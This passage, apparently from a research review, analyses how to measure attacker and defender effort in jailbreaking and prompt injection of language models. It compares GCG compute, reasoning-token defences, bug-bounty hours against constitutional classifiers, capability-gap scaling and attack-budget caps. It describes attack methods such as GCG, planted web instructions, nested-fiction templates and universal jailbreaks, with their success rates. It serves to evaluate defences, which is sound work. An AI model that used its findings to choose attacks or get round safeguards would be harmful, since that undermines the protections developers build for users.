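Howe and colleagues count the compute for the defender's whole training run and for the attacker's work on a single input. They say they want to know how much compute an attacker would need for a chance of breaking the model once. In the notation above, they compare T with one attempt.

An attacker pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones. *TRACE* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, calculates the expected cost per successful jailbreak as the average cost per input divided by the attack success rate (ASR).

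Canale's reanalysis of the Spam classifiers that Howe and colleagues trained gives the defence compute needed to hold a 128-iteration GCG attack to a 10% success rate, so this rule can be applied to real models. If the emails average 200 tokens, one such attack uses about 0.00037% of pretraining compute.

| | 7.6 million parameters | 2.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, as a share of pretraining compute | 0.3% | 0.03% |
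| Attacked emails that use as much compute as the defence | About 810 | About 81 |
| Expected successes among them | About 81 | About 8 |

Against the larger classifier, an attacker has used as much compute as the developer after about eight emails have got through. A thousand successes would take about 125 times as much compute as the defence. These figures assume that every attack runs for all 128 iterations, so an attacker who stopped each attack as soon as it worked would use a little less. The difference between the two classifiers may partly reflect their different training schedules.

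Charging the attacker for M inputs instead of one has the same effect as multiplying its price by M, so the slope doesn't change. With a slope of 0.5, charging for ten inputs instead of one moves the level crossover 100-fold. Howe and colleagues' finding that attack scales faster than defence doesn't depend on how many inputs the attacker pays for, but any statement about which side spends more does.

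M should count separate searches, which may be far fewer than the emails an attacker sends. Howe and colleagues run GCG afresh on each example, but a spammer who gets one advertisement past the filter can send the same text to a million people. The spammer then pays the search cost S once, and each further use costs almost nothing. If every recipient needed a different text, the spammer would have to pay for a new search each time, so the same attack on the same classifier could cost one spammer much more than another.

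### Paying for defence with every answer

Adversarial training puts most of the defender's spending into T, because the trained model needs no more compute per query than before. A developer can also let the model reason for longer before it answers. This costs nothing in advance but adds to h. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this at OpenAI on o1-preview and o1-mini, two early reasoning models that the company has since replaced. They did no adversarial training for these tests and varied only how much the models reasoned.

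In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer or multiply the correct answer by seven. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate usually fell towards zero as reasoning increased. It also fell to zero in most tests where the attacker planted instructions in a web page. Longer reasoning did little against an automated attacker seeking help with harmful activities. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguous rules, which often let the attacker find a wording that the model was allowed to answer.

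They measure the defender's effort as reasoning compute throughout, but the unit of attacker effort changes from test to test:

| Test | Unit of attacker effort |
|---|---|
| Filling the prompt with examples of the wanted behaviour | Prompt tokens |
| An automated attacker that learns from failed attempts | Queries |
| Directly adjusting the numbers that represent input tokens | Optimisation steps |
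| Planting instructions in a web page | Injected passages |

None of these plots can show a level crossover, because they have no common unit for comparing, say, 1,000 prompt tokens with an amount of reasoning. Dollars would help with some of them, since prompt tokens and queries have list prices. An optimisation step has no list price, because API customers can't run one on a closed model. The cost of planting a passage depends on whose web page it goes on.

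Another problem with the plots for the automated attacker is that their horizontal axis partly measures how long the attack lasted. It shows the total compute the model used over the attacker's run, which ends at the first success or after 25 attempts. A run with more failures contains more replies, so total compute rises even if the compute per reply stays the same.

Grouping runs by total compute could make longer reasoning appear to protect a model even when it has no effect. Suppose each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, each reply uses 1,000 reasoning tokens, and a run stops at the first success or after 25 attempts. Every run that ends before the 25th attempt is then a success and uses at most 24,000 tokens. About 8% of runs reach the 25th attempt, and only a tenth of those succeed. The success rate would therefore be 100% for runs using up to 24,000 tokens and 10% for runs using 25,000.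 Grouping runs by the requested level of reasoning would avoid this error, though total compute would still mix the length of each reply with the number of replies.

One test measured attacker effort separately from defender effort by having forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. The results identify the levels only by number, so they don't show how much extra reasoning it took to double the attackers' work.

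The defender doesn't fully control h either. Zaremba and colleagues found that some attacks made o1-mini reason less, which left it more vulnerable. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. Average reasoning compute can therefore rise either because a model is checking its instructions carefully or because an attack has made it reason unproductively.

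How much of h to count as defence is also debatable. Longer reasoning improves ordinary answers, so a developer might pay for much of it even if nobody attacked the model. The defender's cost should include only the reasoning added for robustness.

### Who pays for the reasoning

Companies that sell reasoning models usually charge customers for reasoning tokens. An attacker who sends a jailbreak through a paid account therefore pays for the reasoning used to defend against it, plus the company's margin. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads for someone else, so the victim pays for that reasoning.

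In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested open models on planted instructions and harmful requests, with limits of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions in about 35% of cases at the lowest limit and about 75% at the highest. The prompts told the model not to follow such instructions, which gave it a clear rule to reason about. Extra reasoning made little difference on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every limit.

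At GPT-4o's price for output, 100 reasoning tokens cost 0.1 cents and 16,000 cost 16 cents.

| | Prompt injection (QwQ-32B) | Harmful request (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the reasoning | The victim | The attacker |
| Attack success, lowest to highest limit | 65% to 25% | About 30% throughout |
| Price of the reasoning | Rises 160-fold | Rises 160-fold |
| Attempts per success | Rise 2.6-fold | Unchanged |

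For harmful requests, the attacker would pay 160 times as much for reasoning per success, even though the model had become no more resistant. For prompt injection, the model did become more resistant, but the attacker would need only 2.6 times as many attempts and would pay for none of the reasoning. A chart of dollars per successful attack would therefore show a larger gain for harmful requests, where the defence had not lowered the success rate.

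Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning can make a model less robust if the attacker can read it. They counted an attack as successful if the unwanted content appeared anywhere in the reasoning, even if the final answer left it out. By that measure, one model's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants, because a secret key is just as useful in the reasoning as in the answer, but a planted command may do no harm unless the model acts on it.

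### When extra reasoning helps

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that extra computation at the time of use helps most when training has already prepared the model for the kind of input the attacker creates. They started from a failure in OpenAI's image tests. Images altered to fool other models also succeeded about 46% of the time against a version of o1 that accepts images, and still succeeded 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested.

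To test the idea, McDonald and colleagues compared three related image models with different amounts of adversarial training. The attacker adjusted the pixels step by step to make the model misdescribe an object. As a defence, the researchers told the model to trust a written description over the image, and they added computation by repeating that description. The table gives the average number of steps the attack needed when it could make large changes to the pixels.

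| Adversarial training | Steps without the instruction | Steps with the description repeated five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Heavy | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The same defence added about one step for the untrained model and 38 for the heavily trained one. When the attacker could make only small changes, the lightly trained model benefited too, going from 19 steps to 27. This fits the explanation, since smaller changes keep the image closer to what the model saw in training.

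McDonald and colleagues' results for step-by-step reasoning are less clear-cut. On 200 altered images, reasoning raised accuracy from 38% to 44.5% for the model without adversarial training and from 62% to 73% for the one with heavy adversarial training. Only the second gain was statistically significant, but the two gains differ by just nine images, and McDonald and colleagues did not test whether that difference could be chance. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained 0.5 and 5 percentage points, which suggests that size does not substitute for adversarial training.

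If the hypothesis is right, a dollar spent on reasoning adds more robustness to a model that has already had adversarial training, so T and h can't be considered separately. A curve of attack effort against reasoning compute then applies only to models with similar training, and a developer who evaluates each defence alone will underestimate their combined effect.

Studies from 2026 give further reasons not to count every reasoning token as defence. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, turning reasoning on made Qwen-Flash more vulnerable to planted instructions in seven of eight comparisons across two kinds of attack. In a banking task, one attack's success rate rose from 33% to 66%. According to the paper, this happened because reasoning made the model better at carrying out complicated instructions but no better at recognising which ones came from an attacker.

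*RAPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about safety, measured the share of a model's reasoning that dealt with safety. On one set of attacks, the share was 28% when the model refused and 16% when the attack succeeded. The share fell as attacks became more complex. The gap between refusals and successful attacks could mean that thinking about safety leads to refusals, or that a model already inclined to refuse writes more about safety.

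Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, provide evidence for the latter. They trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four open models at the first reasoning token, and it predicted with 76% to 88% accuracy whether the model would eventually refuse. Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. No model improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three complied more often with both kinds, and the fourth refused more often.

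The *AI Security Leaderboard* nevertheless reports that higher reasoning settings generally make models harder to jailbreak. Both results may hold, because the leaderboard covers closed models whose developers can run a separate monitor on the reasoning and stop a reply before the user sees it. The open models that Ri and colleagues tested had no such monitor. In those models, the decision rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning, so most of the later tokens raised h without making the model safer, though they may have improved its answers.

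## Human hours and capability scores

FLOP and API charges measure an attacker's use of computers, but against the best-guarded chatbots, much of the work is a person thinking of new things to try. Outsiders also can't count FLOP on a closed model. Developers and government evaluators therefore often report how many hours skilled people needed to find a universal jailbreak.

The best-known figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which compares two leading systems released six months apart. Getting the system to answer forbidden questions about biology took an expert 10 minutes with the older one and over 7 hours with the newer one, about 40 times as long.

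The two times measure different kinds of work. The expert spent 10 minutes on the older system, mostly finding and applying a jailbreak that was already public, and 7 hours on the newer one, where the expert had to invent a jailbreak. The 40-fold rise therefore reflects both the strength of the safeguards and how much other people had already published.

Two systems are also too few to establish a trend. If they did show one, attack time would be doubling about every five weeks. The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* nevertheless presents the comparison as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". But the institute found that some very recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks.

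In 2026, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak for harmful cybersecurity requests. The attack took six hours of expert work to develop, according to the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model. The seven-hour result involved requests about a different subject, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards had weakened. After the test, OpenAI changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier one.

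### Thousands of hours against one defence

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published much larger tests of a defence called constitutional classifiers. These are separate models that read the user's input and the chatbot's reply and block forbidden content. They learn from examples that a language model generates using a list of permitted and forbidden topics.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) invited 405 people to attack a prototype. They offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. About 183 actively took part, and none succeeded.

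The researchers estimated the effort from usage logs. They divided time into fixed blocks, counted the blocks in which each person used the system, and adjusted the total using a survey of participants. The estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that it may be too high because it relies on self-reported hours.

Several conditions affect how to interpret those hours. Participants knew how the defence was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit an attack after learning which answers had passed. Some used other language models to help them. The programme paid out $95,000, nearly all of it for results, which works out to about $20 per hour. An expert who could earn $100 an hour elsewhere might have given up early, and a larger prize might have attracted better attackers.

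The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would make it unusable as a product. An improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than an unguarded model and took 23.7% more compute to run. Sharma and colleagues tested this version with automated attacks, not with the bounty participants. The 4,720 hours and the 23.7% therefore describe different systems, and dividing one by the other would not show how much compute a given level of robustness requires.

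Anthropic then opened a classifier-guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them using a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had announced a $20,000 prize for a universal jailbreak on the third day, so the incentive changed during the test. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have responded to attacks as they appeared.

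*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four later designs in the same way. It counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Compute, relative to the last generation | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
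| Single classifier that reads input and reply together | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Two-stage version | 28% | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |
| Production version | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 5 |

These designs rank differently when compared by hours. The four universal jailbreaks for the last generation took an average of 27 hours, and the only one for the single classifier took 100. The high-risk jailbreaks took an average of 33 hours for the two-stage version and 30 for the production version. The production version looks barely better than the last generation by discovery time, but almost four times better by discoveries per query. Cunningham and colleagues prefer the rate per query because the amount of effort differed between tests.

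That rate is uncertain too. If the production version had been no more robust than the last generation, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time.

Compute is a poor measure of defender effort to plot against attacker effort. Between the last generation and the production version, defence compute fell by a factor of 29, while high-risk jailbreaks became rarer. A curve through these two points would wrongly suggest that using less compute on defence makes attacks harder. The improvement came from better design, including a first stage that reuses calculations the chatbot has already made. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the hours their own researchers spent on the defence. The UK AI Security Institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort and resources that companies put into them, but gives no figures for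 these either. These tests can therefore show how many hours an attack took, but not where to place the defence on the horizontal axis.

### Total hours, hours to success and no success

The person who found the production version's one high-risk jailbreak reported spending 30 hours on it, while all the participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. The 30-hour figure leaves out everyone who tried and failed, so it suits an attacker who already knows they have the right skills. Someone hiring a group of red-teamers without knowing who will succeed should expect to pay for closer to 1,736 hours. That estimate is imprecise because it is based on a single success. If every hour had the same chance of success, the 95% interval for the average number of hours per success would run from about 310 to 69,000.

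When nobody succeeds, the hours spent give only a lower bound on the effort needed. If all hours were equally productive, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak would mean, with 95% confidence, that finding one takes at least 1,600 hours on average. But some participants' hours are more productive than others'. Active participants averaged 26 hours each, so if only five of them had the skill to find a universal jailbreak, those five spent about 130 hours in total, and the lower bound falls to 43 hours. A large total is good evidence that amateurs will struggle, but it may be weak evidence about the best attackers.

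The definition of success can matter as much as the hours. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, nine reports answered more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail mark. A rule close to the later definition of a high-risk jailbreak would count these as nine successes in 4,720 hours, or one per 520 hours. At full detail, no report answered more than five questions. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of the high-scoring answers exploited the grading and were much less useful than their scores suggest.

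| Test | Hours | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, prototype | 4,720 in total | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic, public demonstration | 3,700 in total | One universal jailbreak |
| Cunningham and colleagues, production version | 1,736 in total | One high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours of its finder's time |
| UK AI Security Institute, older system | 10 minutes to success | Expert applied a public jailbreak |
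| UK AI Security Institute, newer system | Over 7 hours to success | Expert developed a new universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 6 hours to success | Expert developed a universal jailbreak for cyber requests |

The totals in the thousands and the single-digit times can't go on one graph without adjustment. The totals add up many people's work, most of it unsuccessful, while the short times are how long it took specialists who succeeded.

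### Experience and automation

Experience breaking one system reduces the time needed to break the next. Suppose a newcomer would need 40 hours to break system A and 80 to break system B, but someone who has already broken A would need only 32 to break B. An evaluator who tests A and then B with the same red-teamer would record a drop from 40 hours to 32, although B is twice as hard for a newcomer. Hiring a new red-teamer for each system would avoid this, but real attackers also gain experience, so the 32-hour figure may be closer to the actual threat.

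Anthropic sped up this learning on purpose. In later tests, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones to practise on, along with their grading criteria. This is a sensible way to find flaws, but it probably made an hour in those tests more productive than an hour in the earlier ones.

Automation causes a larger problem because software can replace some of the human hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues don't say how many hours or how much compute it took.

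Developers have begun to automate the search for jailbreaks on a large scale. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports spending the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on Nvidia A100 GPUs on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. If an A100 performs 1.2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, the search would cost about $1 million, enough to pay a $100-an-hour expert for 10,000 hours. To learn whether the search was worth that many expert hours, someone would have to run both kinds of search on the same system and compare what they found.

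Any exchange rate between hours and FLOP would soon be out of date, because better tools and newer models would both shift it. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one model. The unchanged model then needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach the same score on a set of cybersecurity tasks.

The hours an unaided expert needs for an attack can rise while the price of the cheapest attack falls. In a hypothetical example, an expert charges $100 an hour, and AI tools can do the same work at a price that falls tenfold with each generation.

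| Generation | Unaided expert hours | Expert's bill | Price of AI doing an hour's work | AI bill | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $1,000 | $200 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | 40 | $4,000 | $20 | $800 | $800 |
| 3 | 160 | $16,000 | $2 | $320 | $320 |

A chart of expert hours would show safeguards becoming 16 times stronger, even though the cost of an attack fell by two thirds. Once AI is the cheaper option, the cost of an attack falls whenever the price of an automated hour drops faster than the number of hours rises. If an evaluator let the expert use AI and recorded only the expert's own time, the recorded hours would fall, but they would leave out the cost of compute. Reports are more useful when they give assisted hours and the cost of the tools together, with unaided hours as a separate series.

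### Rating both sides by ability

Another approach compares how capable the two sides are instead of how much effort each puts in. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) did this with language models on both sides in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. They tested over 600 pairs of attacker and target, using PAIR, TAP and two similar methods. The 22 attackers came from open model families, and the researchers first fine-tuned them not to refuse to take part. The 29 targets included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

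Each attack had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and a request counted as a success if any attempt worked. For each pair of attacker and target, Panfilov and colleagues kept the result of the most successful method. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 14 subjects. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its MMLU-Pro score.

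To compare the two sides, they took the logit, or log odds, of each score and subtracted one from the other:

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

They then fitted a straight line for each target:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

Plotting the success rate as an ordinary percentage turns this line into an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. The success rate is high when the attacker is much more capable than the target and falls steeply once the target is the more capable one. The formula is also a power law in odds. If k is 1.73, doubling the target's odds of a right answer divides the attacker's odds of success by 2^1.73, or about 3.3.

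The line fitted to the gap explained, on average, 64% of the variation for each target (R² = 0.64). The fit was weaker for some of the most capable targets, with an R² between 0.44 and 0.55 for OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models scored higher than every attacker in the study, so they are the closest available guide to future targets.

The three Llama 2 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 were far more robust than their scores predicted. The constant b measures how much targets differ in robustness when attacker and target have the same score.

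| Target | k | b | ASR at equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 1.18 | −4.15 | 2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 1.23 | −1.78 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 1.65 | 1.52 | 82% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 2.30 | 2.98 | 95% |

With no capability gap, the success rate ranges from 2% to 95%. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2's safety training made it refuse too readily, and that the Llama 3 model had adversarial training. If so, b includes the defensive effort that other researchers try to put on a separate axis. Panfilov and colleagues note that compute spent on safety training might be a better measure of defence, but developers rarely disclose it.

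### The forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues used a median line (k = 1.73, b = −0.79), which leaves out the four outliers, to predict how people will fare against future models. Assuming that a human red-teamer would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro, they forecast that human attackers will succeed less often as models improve.

The value given for b, −0.79, doesn't match the paper's table of fits. Of the 23 non-outlier targets in the table, 19 have a positive b, and the median is 1.23. The −0.79 may instead be the gap at which half of attacks succeed, which would make the constant in the formula 1.73 × 0.79, or about 1.37. This is an inference from the numbers, but it makes a large difference to the forecast.

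| Target's score | Human ASR if b = −0.79 | Human ASR if half succeed at a gap of −0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% | 94% |
| 0.898 | 31% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 51% |
| 0.99 | 0.7% | 6% |

The success rate falls in both columns, but in the second column people still succeed half the time against a target that scores 0.95.

The fall also depends on how the study defines the gap. Panfilov and colleagues tried four definitions and chose the difference in logits, although the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores fitted slightly better, with an average R² of 0.66 against 0.64. They expect the logit to distinguish better between models near the top of the scale, where they had little data. As a target approaches a perfect score, the logit gap grows without limit, so the predicted success rate falls to zero. The logarithm of the ratio can't go below log(0.898/1), or −0.11. With a slope chosen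 to match the logit line at a score of 0.4, and starting from the 80% in the table, the human success rate would fall only to about 74% against a perfect target. The existing data can't rule out either forecast, so the predicted collapse comes largely from how the gap is defined.

The forecast also holds the human's ability fixed, although people learn from each success and can use AI. If attackers always have a model as capable as their target, the gap stays at zero and the predicted success rate stops falling. The same formula predicts that attacks on a model already in use will succeed more often as attackers improve. Suppose a target scores 0.80 and the best available attacker improves from 0.62, the highest score among the study's attackers, to 0.80. On the second reading of b, the predicted success rate rises from 45% to 80%. Panfilov and colleagues draw the same conclusion and recommend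 retesting deployed systems whenever a much stronger open model appears.

Effort is also fixed at 25 attempts per request. People attacking Anthropic's production classifiers sent an average of 114 queries an hour. At that pace, a person would send about 3,400 in 30 hours. If attempts were independent, a 6% chance of success over 25 attempts would become about 50% over 300. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the rise would be slower, but a low success rate within 25 attempts is still weak evidence that a persistent person will fail.

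The score of 0.898 is a doubtful assumption, since few people could answer 90% of hard questions in law, physics, medicine and eleven other subjects. If a skilled red-teamer scored 0.60, the formula would predict a success rate against a target scoring 0.898 of only 2% or 16%, depending on how b is interpreted. A person's skill at jailbreaking may not depend on such knowledge at all. Among the model attackers, success correlated more strongly with scores in psychology and other social sciences than with those in science and engineering, and Panfilov and colleagues speculate that persuasion is part of the skill.

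A knowledge test may be an even poorer measure of defence. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition, and found an R² of only 0.097. Panfilov and colleagues found an R² of 0.83 between a target's MMLU-Pro score and its vulnerability, but only after removing four outliers. Their targets also ranged from very weak models to leading ones, which makes a strong correlation easier to find.

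The institute also found that a single model took experts much longer to jailbreak for biological misuse than for other harmful requests. Davies (2025), one of the institute's researchers, put the times at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other requests in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. A model has the same MMLU-Pro score whatever the request, so the capability gap can't explain that thirtyfold difference. The institute attributes it to some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, covering only one category of request.

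## Fixed attack budgets

Most evaluations set the same attack cap for every model, such as 25 attempts per request. A cap can limit iterations (steps in a search), queries (messages sent to the target), or attempts (finished tries that a judge scores), and these counts can differ greatly for the same attack.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models. Two of the attacks, GCG and a template called DeepInception that wraps the request in nested fiction, were each scored on one reply per request. On Vicuna, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, GCG succeeded on 34% of requests and DeepInception on 32%. The two attacks had equal budgets when measured in attempts, but GCG searched through 128,000 candidate strings (250 steps with 512 candidates each), while DeepInception only filled in a template.

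Capping iterations also lets compute vary between models. In the classifier study by Howe and colleagues, ten GCG iterations take about 1,500 times as many FLOP against the largest Pythia model as against the smallest. Fixing FLOP instead would change how much searching the attack can do on each model. A budget large enough for ten iterations on the largest model would allow about 15,000 on the smallest, and a budget for ten iterations on the smallest would not be enough to test a single string on the largest. Researchers can fix iterations to test whether two models resist the same search, or fix FLOP to represent an attacker with a fixed amount of hardware.

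Even with the same number of iterations, the search may make more progress on one model than on another. GCG measures its progress with a loss, a number that falls as the output the attacker wants becomes more likely. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) measured this loss over 150 iterations on models that can save computing by answering from an intermediate layer. The loss was nearly the same at every depth after about 50 iterations on the model based on Llama 2, but on the model based on Llama 3, the loss for answers from layer 15 stayed well above the loss at other depths for all 150 iterations.

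A higher loss at the cap can mean that the search is unfinished or that it has gone as far as it can. If the loss is still falling, the result at the cap understates how vulnerable the model is. If the loss has levelled off, more iterations of the same attack won't help, though a different attack might. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that GCG succeeded less often against larger models and suggested that larger models make the search harder. If so, larger models may have just as many weaknesses, which a better search method could find.

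### How the cap selects part of the curve

Howe and colleagues used these caps for their classifiers. The last column follows from the settings of each attack.

| Attack | Tasks | Iterations | Most strings tested per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | IMDB, Spam, PasswordMatch | 10 | 1,280 |
| GCG | WordLength, Helpful, Harmless | 2 | 256 |
| RandomToken | All | 1,280 | 1,280 |
| BEAST | All | 25 | About 1,200 |
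| GCG, after adversarial training | All | 128 | 16,384 |

The researchers varied GCG's strength between tasks to keep the success rate away from 0% and 100%, where all models look alike. This is sensible for a single plot, but the strength they chose partly determines how large the differences between models appear.

Suppose an attack's odds of success against both a small model and a large one quadruple each time the number of iterations doubles. The attack reaches a 50% success rate after 3 iterations on the small model and after 6 on the large one.

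| Iterations | Small model | Large model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 7 points |
| 4 | 64% | 31% | 33 points |
| 10 | 92% | 74% | 18 points |
| 128 | 99.9% | 99.8% | Almost none |

Attacking the large model takes exactly twice as many iterations at every success rate, but an evaluator who uses a single iteration cap could report a gap of 33 points or none, depending on the cap.

The size effects that Howe and colleagues found on different tasks are hard to compare because the attack budgets differed. GCG ran for ten iterations on IMDB, where it succeeded far less often against larger models, but for only two on WordLength, where model size made no visible difference. The low cap probably doesn't fully explain the WordLength result, because their curves over a range of budgets also show that size had little effect on how quickly success rose with compute on that task.

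No single attack budget suits models before and after adversarial training. Before training, a 128-iteration attack succeeded on more than 90% of inputs on several tasks, which leaves little room to see differences between models. A much weaker attack would show those differences but would hardly ever succeed after many rounds of training.

### Rankings that reverse

He and colleagues re-evaluated 11 published attacks on five models, with up to 100 target calls per request. A target call is one response generated by the attacked model, including refusals and replies to exploratory messages. Ten replies returned in one batch count as ten calls.

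Against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, TAP led best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after 5 target calls, but best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5% after 100. The averages over all five models on JailbreakBench show further changes in the ranking of attacks. Rainbow Teaming builds a varied collection of prompts, and ReNeLLM rewrites the request and places it inside another task.

| Target calls | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
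|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

ReNeLLM ranks first at every budget, but the order below it depends on the budget. PAIR ranks above best-of-N and Rainbow Teaming at 5 calls but well below both at 100.

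The budget at which TAP and best-of-N swap ranks depends on the target model. On the 200 HarmBench requests, TAP still led by 85.0% to 54.5% against GPT-4o after 100 calls, while best-of-N led by 71.0% to 22.5% against gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. A crossing in the average therefore depends partly on which models the researchers included. The final 4.5-point lead against the Llama model amounts to only nine requests. He and colleagues recalculated the curves on 2,000 random resamples of the requests and found that the broad pattern held, but they warn against drawing strong conclusions from small gaps at a single budget. They didn't rerun the attacks, so the resampling doesn't measure random variation between runs.

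Some attacks can't use a large budget. CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, has eight fixed templates. He et al. set the target models to give the same reply to the same prompt, so a ninth call would only repeat an earlier reply. CodeAttack averaged 90.7% on HarmBench with at most eight calls, while best-of-N averaged 81.3% with up to 100 calls.

Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna when they changed the budgets of two attacks. They first gave DeepInception one reply per request, and gave an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request five separate searches of up to five rounds each. The rewriting attack led by 64% to 32%. When they gave DeepInception five replies and cut the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%.

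This comparison changed the number of replies and also cut rewriting's starting points from five to one. The scoring rule may matter too. In the main tests, only the last revision from each search counted, so 25 generated replies yielded five scored ones. If the same rule applied in the second test, rewriting had one scored reply against DeepInception's five. Nguyen and colleagues used only 50 requests and didn't repeat the experiment, so the exact size of the reversal is uncertain.

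The result also supports an objection to equal caps. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a framework for reproducing published attacks, reports the average number of tokens per query alongside the success rate, and keeps each attack's original settings because a single forced budget may change how a method is meant to work. An attack designed to run five parallel searches is arguably a different attack when it runs only one. But if each method keeps its own budget, a higher success rate may only reflect more attempts. Testing each method over a range of budgets, including the one its designers intended, avoids having to choose between a common budget and the original ones.

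How an attack uses its queries can matter more than how many it makes. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), increasing the number of queries from one to 100 against a defended Llama model raised the success rate by 62 points for a code-based version of best-of-N and by 3 points for a version that altered characters.

Repetition alone can also look like a successful attack. When Nguyen and colleagues asked Llama 2 50 plain requests once each, it gave no harmful answers. When they asked each one 100 times at an ordinary sampling setting, their language-model judge flagged at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand gave 42%. An attack that reaches 50% in 100 tries should therefore be compared with 100 tries of the plain request, because comparing it with a single try would attribute the effect of repetition to the attack.

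### Target calls and attacker calls

He et al. cap the number of calls an attack can make to the target model, rather than its total FLOP, partly because companies limit access to their models. Every attack on a closed model also has to call the target, whereas only some attacks use a second model. Anyone can count these calls, even when the target's size is secret.

The results on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model show details that a combined total would hide. The attacker model has 7 billion parameters, so calls to the two models take similar compute for text of the same length.

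| Attack | Target calls allowed to reach 60% | Average attacker calls |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 |

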